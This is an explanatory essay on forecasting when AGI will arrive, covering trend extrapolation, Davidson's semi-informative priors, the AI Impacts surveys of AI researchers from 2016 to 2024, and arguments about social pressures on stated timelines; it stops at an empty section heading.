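Linear extrapolation can greatly overestimate the time remaining when progress accelerates. Suppose a program's score has doubled every five years for twenty years and is now 5% of the human score. It gained a little under 5 percentage points in that time, so a straight line puts human level about 400 years away. If the score keeps doubling every five years, the program will reach human level after 4.3 more doublings, or about 22 years.

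Computing power, AI researchers' main input, has grown exponentially. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates that computing became 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, with the price falling more than a thousandfold every twenty years on average. If the trend continued for another century, then by one very rough estimate the budget that trained the language model GPT-3 in 2020 would buy about as much computation as the nervous systems of all animals performed during evolution. By then a subfield moving at 5% every twenty years would be only a third of the way to human level. Such slow progress is hard to believe, given that evolution produced human intelligence with about that much computation and no engineers.

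Hanson could reply that AI is held back not by computing power but by the many separate tricks researchers still have to discover. Moravec's forecast failed largely for that reason. But progress has since been faster than a linear extrapolation implied. In 2016 Henry Kautz said that work on language had come 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, which implies another 180 years at the same rate. Within a decade, AI systems were translating, summarising and holding long conversations, and doing much of it as well as people.

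### How often technology jumps

AI might suddenly leap ahead of its trend, as Yudkowsky expected, even if that trend is already accelerating. Forecasters can consider how often other technologies have made such leaps to judge how likely this is. AI Impacts looked for examples in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020).

The researchers started with inventions that they or others thought might have caused a leap, such as the cotton gin. For each one they looked for measures with a usable history, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in 21 areas. They then measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600, and five years later a new invention took it to 800. At the previous rate, that rise of 200 units would have taken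 100 years. It took five, so the leap was 95 years.

They found 88 leaps of more than ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Many of these came from sparse or irregular data. After they removed leaps where the earlier trend was too unclear to show a real break, 14 leaps of at least a hundred years remained, in 12 of the 38 trends. Ten events caused these 14 leaps, because one event could affect several trends.

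They found that nuclear weapons represented a leap of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable represented a leap of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a message. They found no leap of even ten years in the two AI trends they studied, which were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. For the contest, they had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's.

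The share of trends with a leap, about a third, is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts searched for leaps, and AI Impacts (2019) describes its cases as heavily skewed towards them. The rate of large, clear leaps is more useful. Even in this skewed sample, they occurred about once per thousand years of trend, which suggests a chance of about 2% at most that any one measure will have such a leap in the next twenty years.

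This evidence has two limits for forecasters. First, the size of a leap depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. They found several leaps of more than ten years in the weight of British warships if they assumed exponential growth, and none if they assumed a steadily accelerating curve. Second, a leap in one measure may matter less than it seems. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons gave more explosive power for the money when they first appeared. An AI could likewise leap ahead on one test without coming much closer to doing every job.

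### A prior from years of failure

Hanson's methods and the study of leaps don't give a forecaster a simple starting probability. Davidson tried to supply one for AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asked what probability that person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

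He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for an event whose chances are completely unknown. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. After 64 years without AGI, that makes one success in 66 observations, so the chance of AGI arriving in the next year is 1/66. The chance over 16 years is 20%.

The rule's starting estimates are too high for such an ambitious project. Before any research has taken place, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since counting in months instead of years raises it to 99%.

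Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, f. This amounts to imagining one success in 1/f observations. With f = 1/300, there is one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After n real years of failure, the total is 1/f + n observations, still with one success, so

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

From 1956 to 2020 there were 65 years of failure. With f = 1/300, the chance for 2021 is 1/365, and the chance of another failure is 364/365. If 2021 does fail, the chance of failure in 2022 is 365/366, and so on up to 379/380 in 2036. When these 16 fractions are multiplied together, each top number after the first cancels the bottom number before it, leaving 364/380. In general, for T more years,

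chance of no success = (1/f + n − 1) ÷ (1/f + n − 1 + T)

Since 364/380 is 95.8%, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. The other values of f work in the same way.

| f | Years of research for a 50% chance, from 1956 | Chance for 2021 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99 | 1/165 | 16/180 = 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 1/365 | 16/380 = 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1/1065 | 16/1080 = 1.5% |

The years of failure change the answer less than one might expect. If someone started with a yearly chance of 1/300, 65 years of failure would reduce it by less than a fifth. Davidson points out that the failures alone cannot justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5%. Anyone with an estimate that low must also have thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

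### Where the first-year chance comes from

Almost everything therefore depends on f, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it.

He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he cautiously estimated a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to f = 1/300. A more optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years gives f = 1/50.

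Inventions that transformed work and society are much rarer. Davidson counted two in all of history, and allowed for technology advancing much faster now than it once did. He concluded that f should be below 1/130, because AGI in particular must be less likely than a transformative invention of any kind.

He also applied the same reasoning to other technologies. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies, and a high value of f implies that several will arrive within a decade, that value is probably too high. This suggested an upper limit for f of about 1/100. The best data came from well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had solved at a rate of about one in 170 per year, but he thought this class was the least like AGI.

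Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson's second version therefore counts each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as one attempt. He assumed that a typical field grows by about 4.3% a year, and used the growth in published papers, about 11% a year, to estimate the growth of AI research. Each calendar year of AI research then counts as roughly two and a half years in a typical field. There have been about 160 failures, and about 40 more attempts will follow by 2036. With f = 1/300, the formula gives 40/499, or 8%. This is almost double the original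 figure, because the extra future attempts raise the chance by more than the extra past failures lower it.

His third version counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. The result depends on how much companies spend, and Davidson considered two cases for 2036, one in which the largest training run costs $100 million and one in which it costs $100 billion. His central estimate was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to starting the count around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

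He then combined the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers' work | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

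The low column also uses lower values of f, while the high column uses higher values and mostly starts the count in 2000. Davidson chose the weights by intuition.

### What "not yet" leaves out

Someone using this method updates only on whether AGI has arrived. If they started with f = 1/300 and counted calendar years, they would have seen 71 failures by the end of 2026. Their chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 10/380, or 2.6%, down from 4.2% six years earlier. The estimate would be the same whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or the best system was one small improvement away from AGI. The Metaculus forecasters whose median moved earlier by decades over roughly the same years were responding to what AI systems could do, which the calendar-year method leaves out. Counting computing power instead would have captured the growth in spending, but not the resulting improvements in AI capabilities.

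Davidson left this evidence out on purpose. He meant the result as a starting point that forecasters would adjust for the abilities of real systems. In 2021 he thought this adjustment should lower the probability for the next few years, because the best AI was still far from AGI. Once systems improve, the adjustment can raise the probability instead.

The method also treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which is unrealistic if researchers have to solve several problems in order. AGI would then be almost impossible at first and become more likely with each problem solved. Davidson tried models of this kind and found that, after a few decades, they gave yearly probabilities within a factor of two of his own estimates, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to consider that there may be only one.

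One reader of Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone give it a probability. Davidson answers that nobody needs to take the trials literally. Choosing f = 1/300 means that, in 1956, one would have given AGI even odds of arriving within 299 years. That belief is meaningful, though there is little evidence for any particular number.

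### Choosing the reference class

Hanson had been recommending the outside view for technology since at least 2005, when he asked on a mailing list whether the inside view leads people to overestimate technical change. Another member replied, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that the outside view had worked for Kahneman's textbook because the right comparison was obvious. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often wrong that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

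Crude base-rate arguments about AI contradict each other. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky described a commenter who placed the idea of an intelligence explosion among "beliefs in coming of a new world", none of which had come true. Hanson placed it among the great transitions in growth, which made another one seem overdue. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and suspected that people search selectively for a class that supports what they already think.

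Davidson's calculation has the same problem, though less obviously. He started counting in 1956, but people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Starting in 5000 BC adds almost 7,000 years of failure and reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, almost regardless of f. Davidson objected that far less technological progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted for only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% to 5% with f = 1/100. The adjustment is sensible, but it relies on a view about what causes invention, so it brings back part of the inside view.

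In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. The phrase originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people had since used it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for known biases and distrusting any conclusion that sounded strange. Studies showing that reference classes improve forecasts do not establish that all these other practices do.

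His advice is useful here because Hanson's growth periods and poll and Davidson's formula could all be called "the outside view", but they can go wrong for different reasons. The growth periods depend on two or three events, the poll depends on researchers' impressions and a straight-line extrapolation, and the formula depends on f. Calling all three "the outside view" hides these assumptions, which a critic would need to check.

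No rule determines the right reference class, but forecasters can make the choice less arbitrary. They can choose classes before working out what each one implies, which makes it harder to pick one for the forecast it gives. They can use several classes, as Davidson did, and explain how much weight they give each. They can also test a method on older data, as Hanson did with his figures up to 1900, or apply it to other technologies and see whether the results are absurd.

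Forecasters can also give less weight to reference classes that fit the record poorly. With f = 1/2, which is Laplace's rule, the chance of seeing no AGI in 65 years was only 1/66, or 1.5%. With f = 1/300 it was 82%, and with f = 1/1000 it was 94%. The 65 years without AGI are therefore strong evidence against Laplace's rule but barely distinguish between the other two values.

The remaining disagreement matters because it changes how much other evidence a forecaster needs. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts from Davidson's central estimate of 8% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 12 to reach even odds of AGI by 2036. The required ratio is less than 5 for his high estimate of 18% and 99 for his low estimate of 1%.

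## 2016 to 2024: what repeated surveys of AI researchers show

The old collections of predictions came mostly from people who volunteered them, and Davidson's base rates leave out what researchers see in their own work. A survey of everyone who publishes in AI can help with both problems. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has run such a survey four times with almost the same questions. The forecasts barely changed for six years, but between 2022 and 2023 the predicted arrival date moved more than a decade earlier.

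### How the survey works

For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the group wrote to about 20,000 people, every author it could reach who had published in the past year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Earlier rounds had covered only two of the conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025 to answer critics, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The group paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. Of those contacted, 15% answered at least one question, compared with about 17% in 2022.

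*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. To fit in more questions, the researchers put most of them to random subsets of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered questions about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). A random half of respondents saw fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the chance of reaching the milestone by each.

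Either way, each person supplies three points. The survey team fits a gamma distribution to them, which gives a smooth curve of that person's probability for every future year, and then averages all the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The year 2047 is when the average of respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, not the typical respondent's median. That average could mean that everyone gives even odds of HLMI by then, or that half the respondents are certain of it and the other half are sure it will take longer. Similarly, the 2023 average of 10% by 2027 would result if one respondent in five gave even odds of HLMI by then and the rest gave it no chance.

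In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment. The choice of curve matters most when people expect a long wait. Suppose someone gives chances of 6%, 11% and 25% for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but doesn't say when the chance would reach 50%. A gamma curve with a constant yearly chance fits all three answers and reaches 50% after about 120 years. A log-normal curve, another common choice, misses only the first answer, by one percentage point, and reaches 50% after about 150 years.

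The forecast date also depends on how answers are combined. In the first report on the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, or 2116. The average of the fitted curves, which also includes people who saw the fixed-years wording, reaches 50% in 2136.

| Round | When people answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
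|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2024 | 1,580 | – | – |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year. It did not release the 2024 results until 2026. The subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", indicates an earlier date but does not give a year. Because researchers answered in 2024, the results cannot show how they reacted to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

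### Every task, but not every job?

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do the tasks that make up any job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put FAOL 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. Because respondents were randomly assigned one question or the other, the two groups should have held similar views, so the gap must come mainly from differences between the questions.

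The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives several possible explanations for the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but this would explain the whole gap only if respondents thought a severe and lasting setback quite likely. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when thinking about jobs but not when thinking about tasks. Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions specified "feasibility, not adoption".

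The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. Many respondents had therefore just been thinking about how hard it would be to automate work like their own, while those who got the HLMI question had not.

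The gap is hard to read as a real forecast that machines will do every task by the middle of the century but every job only in the next century. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions within 30 years of HLMI. If HLMI came in 2047, those 30 years would end in 2077, almost forty years before the average forecast for FAOL reaches 50%. In *AI Impacts Survey* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to build AI that does everything better and then leave it unused for generations, even while AI was doing the AI research.

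### Asking for a year or a probability

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' answers implied later dates for HLMI when they were asked how likely it was within a fixed number of years than when they were asked how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. In 2023, the first group reached a 50% chance after 34 years and the second after 17. The wording should make no difference, because someone who expects even odds of HLMI in 17 years should give it a chance of more than 50% in 20 years.

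Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The combined forecast, 24 years or 2047, falls between about 2040 for one wording and about 2057 for the other. That 17-year gap is larger than the forecast's fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The surveyors used a third method, repeating their 2016 question about how far each respondent's own area had come. A straight-line extrapolation from the answers gave a median wait of 19 years in 2023. The same survey yields waits of 17, 19, 24, 34 and 93 years for human-level performance, depending on the question and the method of combining the answers. The 2047 date attributed to AI researchers comes from one combination of question and method.

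Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than any single date. If a wording always makes people's forecasts ten years too late, the error cancels out when two rounds are compared. The surveyors used both wordings in every round, and even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years first reported for 2022.

### What moved between 2022 and 2023

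Sampling chance is very unlikely to explain the fall in the HLMI date. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large among people who saw the fixed-probabilities wording would arise in about one in 10,000 surveys. For FAOL, the figure was about one in 200.

The forecast date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier and the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the wait for each shrank by a similar proportion. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or 37%, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, or 35%. More than half of the 48-year change reversed a 28-year move in the other direction between 2016 and 2022, so the FAOL date moved 20 years earlier overall from 2016 to 2023.

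Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 had earlier forecasts in the second round and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year earlier. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, a task whose forecast moved from 2032 to 2031 would have gone from ten years away to eight, since a year passed between the rounds, and that is a drop of only a fifth.

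The forecasts that fell most included those for writing a bestselling novel, translating a newly discovered language, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing simple Python code. Forecasts for assembling Lego from instructions and playing StarCraft from video rose. Language models had improved greatly between the rounds, and most of the large falls were for tasks that involve writing, code or mathematics. Respondents seem to have changed their forecasts moderately for the skills they had seen improve, and more for everything at once.

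Respondents' reports of progress in their own areas hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 56% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and in 2023, 60% did. Both figures were below the 67% of 2016, when the forecast date for HLMI was 14 years later than in 2023. A widespread sense among respondents that their own areas had suddenly sped up is therefore probably not why the forecasts shortened in 2023.

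### How much could come from a different sample

The 2023 round drew on six venues instead of two, so a change in who was surveyed might explain part of the fall. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with those from the four new venues and found similar opinions.

Where respondents had studied made more difference. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and the gap ran in the same direction in all three rounds. But if the share of respondents who had studied in Asia rose by 30 percentage points, the average date would be only about three years earlier, so the mix would have to change enormously to produce a 13-year fall.

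Newcomers drawn to the field by ChatGPT are also unlikely to explain the fall. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than a year before the 2023 round, and the surveyors invited only people who had already published. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. Most of the fall therefore probably reflects a real change of opinion among similar researchers.

A change in the average forecast between surveys doesn't show that any individual researcher changed their mind. Each round samples a changing population, since the surveyors invite whoever has published recently. Suppose half the researchers expect HLMI in 2040, half expect it in 2080, and nobody ever changes their mind. If enough of the second group stop publishing to leave it at a quarter of the field, the average date moves from 2060 to 2050. Individual forecasts can also change without moving the overall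 date. That date barely changed from 2016 to 2022, but many people may have moved their forecasts earlier while as many others moved theirs later.

To tell these cases apart, surveyors have to question the same people twice. Zhang and colleagues came closest in this period, when they resurveyed respondents from the 2016 round in late 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). A fixed panel, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's (*Introducing LEAP*), does this routinely.

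A panel also measures change more precisely than separate samples do. Researchers' forecasts differ by decades, which adds noise to any comparison between separate samples. Comparing each person's answers across rounds cancels out the lasting differences between people. If the correlation between a person's answers in two rounds is 0.8, a panel needs only a fifth as many people as separate samples to measure the average change equally well. But a panel gradually becomes less representative of the field as members drop out and new researchers arrive.

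### The people who did not answer

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that this is normal for such a survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it also implied a rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

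A normal response rate can still leave a large bias. Suppose 15% of the researchers invited to a survey respond, giving an average chance of 50% that HLMI will arrive by 2047, and the rest would have given 40%. The true average for the field is then 41.5%. A larger sample would not remove this bias, because it comes from the difference in views between those who respond and those who don't.

Critics have suspected that people worried about AI are more likely to answer the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat and that critics accuse of distracting from AI's current harms. Grace agrees that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but says there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said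 they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, both among respondents who had thought little about the subject and among the whole group.

That comparison answers the question well for extinction, but it does not settle whether enthusiasts pull the HLMI date earlier. Any such effect is limited, because even if the 10.3% were all certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, everyone else would still have to average 44% for the overall figure to be 50%. Removing them would make the date later, but the forecast would still not be sceptical.

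Some people refuse to take part for the opposite reason. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Only 12 of the tens of thousands did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. One worry was that it would help campaigns to slow AI down. Grace doubts that such refusals are common, but 12 replies are far too few to tell.

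The group looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not answered, so it could measure some of the differences between them and the respondents. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Since they expected HLMI earlier, their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late. If people who had studied in Asia were 40% of those invited, they would be about 34% of respondents, and correcting the shortfall would move the average date by less than a year.

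Checks of this kind can find only the differences that someone thinks to measure. They also do not measure bias in who becomes an AI researcher. If people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field, as AI Impacts had suggested earlier, that bias would remain even if every author responded.

Surveys that invite published authors may also miss AI company staff who work on unpublished systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure this difference across the field, but they suggest that a survey with more company staff would give earlier dates. Those staff may know more about the newest systems, or they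 may have joined because they already believed in rapid progress.

### Does publishing in AI make someone a good forecaster?

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Researchers know which methods work and which problems those methods have not solved. But the arrival date of high-level machine intelligence also depends on investment, the supply of computer chips and whether entirely new methods appear, and few researchers study all of these. They also don't get the quick, repeated feedback on such forecasts that makes expert judgment good in other fields.

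The forecasts for specific tasks offer a partial test of the researchers' accuracy. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. This suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic, but the survey design could also have produced later dates. The surveyors kept every task on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and respondents could name only future dates. If AI had mastered a task in 2021, respondents in 2023 would still have given it a date after 2023, and the 2016 forecast could have wrongly looked too early.

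Grace does not claim that the dates are reliable. The AI Impacts FAQ calls them rough estimates and says the respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far wrong. It argues that governments already act on guesses about AI when they decide whether to regulate it, and that guesses from thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. This is a fair argument for running the survey, but it does not show that the average is close to the truth, which would require individual errors to cancel out.

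Averaging forecasts cancels errors only if they point in different directions. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and talk to one another, so many of them could be wrong in the same way. They also may not notice how much their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, only 10% said "a lot", although individual forecasts ranged across many decades. The larger sample in 2023 made the estimate of average opinion more precise, but the respondents' forecasts had not moved closer together, and surveying more people would not reduce an error that most of them shared.

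## 2017 to 2022: social explanations of stated timelines

AI researchers could all be wrong in the same way because they read the same papers, or because some dates are more comfortable to say aloud than others. From 2017 onwards, several writers argued that forecasters were responding to embarrassment, money and one another as well as to evidence, but disagreed about whether these pressures made forecasts too early or too late.

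### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of groups, according to *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the experiment. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups.

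Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the students' failure to react to the smoke to a fear of looking panicky. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all saw only calm people. He argues that a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false.

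Yudkowsky argued that no event short of AGI will make it socially safe to say that AGI is close, because people can always explain away an impressive result. When Deep Blue won at chess, people mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human players of the board game Go in 2016, seemed to him to use more general methods, but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easy too.

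Yudkowsky did not expect experts to see AGI coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. An engineer who can't see how to solve a problem feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty, and most researchers know less than the leading team. Yudkowsky picked these examples because the experts were wrong, and he accepts that others said "fifty years" and were right. The examples show that an expert's sense of how hard a problem is gives weak evidence about when it will be solved, but they give no reason to think AGI is near.

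Yudkowsky's evidence for social pressure came partly from a conference panel, where most of the famous researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50–60% on that test, and within months a new method scored up to 70%.

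Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had no real model of progress and had been saying what was expected of sober scientists. But his question was harder than it looks, because AGI would require many advances, and someone can reasonably doubt that they will all come soon without knowing which small one will come next. He also cited the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations in the 2016 survey as an example of people giving socially desirable answers, though the order of the questions may explain much of that gap.

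### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agreed that people hide their fear but doubted that fire alarms stop them from doing so. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person sitting among actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. Ten people died when a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979. All of them were in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

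In her view, people usually respond to danger gradually, and embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. She thinks scientists came to worry about the ozone layer and genetic engineering in this way, with a few people speaking up early and making it easier for others to do the same.

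The years since have fitted Grace's account better. No single event settled the matter, but the surveyed date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and prominent researchers now say openly that AGI may be a few years away. Yudkowsky was right that the argument would continue. He imagined that shortly before AGI arrived, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is.

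Grace also questioned whether fear of looking scared explains the experiment at all. Most of the students who stayed in the room said they had never thought there was a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see how they reacted. Embarrassment explains that result poorly. Diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves it to someone else to help, explains it better.

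Grace added that she would find it almost as hard to get up and leave if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. She suspects that people mostly dislike standing out, whatever the reason. If so, social pressure would lead people to give later dates in a university department where talk of AGI sounds silly, and earlier dates among friends who all expect AGI soon.

### Money, secrecy and reputation

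In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had co-written a paper on AI safety with Yudkowsky, argued that the main pressure on forecasters was to predict early dates, because projects that promise quick results attract money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that a computer would simulate a human brain within ten years. He later won European Union support for the Human Brain Project, which had a planned budget of more than €1 billion, and many scientists soon considered it a failure. Japan's government spent about $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on a new kind of computer that was supposed to produce AI but did not. Taylor also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, and took it as a sign of how far the distortion had spread.

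She thought secrecy made the problem worse. Some people who worried about AI preferred to discuss it privately, so that reckless people wouldn't learn how to build AGI sooner. Outsiders then had no way to check the arguments for an early date. Some of those arguments may be dangerous to publish, but outsiders can't distinguish them from bad arguments without seeing them.

Taylor also cited the way AI researchers treated critics. When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticised deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, some researchers told him to propose an alternative or to stop going to the press. Taylor pointed out that a critic who must offer a better route to AGI can never say that there isn't one yet. This was her weakest evidence, because several of those researchers did not expect AGI soon. One of them, Zachary Lipton, replied that he was more sceptical about near-term AGI than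 Marcus. Taylor answered that such demands shield predictions of early AGI from criticism, whatever the people making the demands believe.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about pressures towards late dates. If such essays are easy to write whichever way the overall bias runs, reading one should not change anyone's mind about its direction. He added that most people he knew with early timelines worked for nonprofits, so business incentives did not explain their views. Taylor did not think she could have honestly written the opposite essay.

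Others described incentives to give late dates, which Taylor's essay had left out. Researchers who remembered the AI winters feared that hype would lead to another collapse in funding, and they saw late dates as the respectable position. Saying that AGI was remote but that narrower AI would transform industry also attracted money without raising awkward questions about danger. Taylor replied that courts let each side argue its own case, and that one case may turn out to be stronger. That is a fair defence of writing a one-sided essay, but it doesn't justify accepting the essay's conclusion before hearing the other side.

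Early and late predictions also carry different reputational risks. If someone predicts AGI by 2027 and it doesn't come, everyone can see the mistake in 2028. A prediction of 2080 can be proved wrong before then only if AGI arrives early, and the person who made it will probably have retired by 2080. A cautious academic therefore has reason to choose a late date. A little-known writer may gain more from the attention an early date brings than they lose by being wrong.

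It is hard to say which pressures are stronger overall. AI Impacts' comparison of public statements with surveys provides limited evidence. The surveys that differed from the statements gave dates about a decade later. If embarrassment about early dates were the main pressure, people should have given earlier dates in surveys, where nobody would link the answers to them. But people with early dates are also more eager to publish them, so the comparison reflects both who chooses to speak publicly and what people are willing to say.

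### The charge that warnings are marketing

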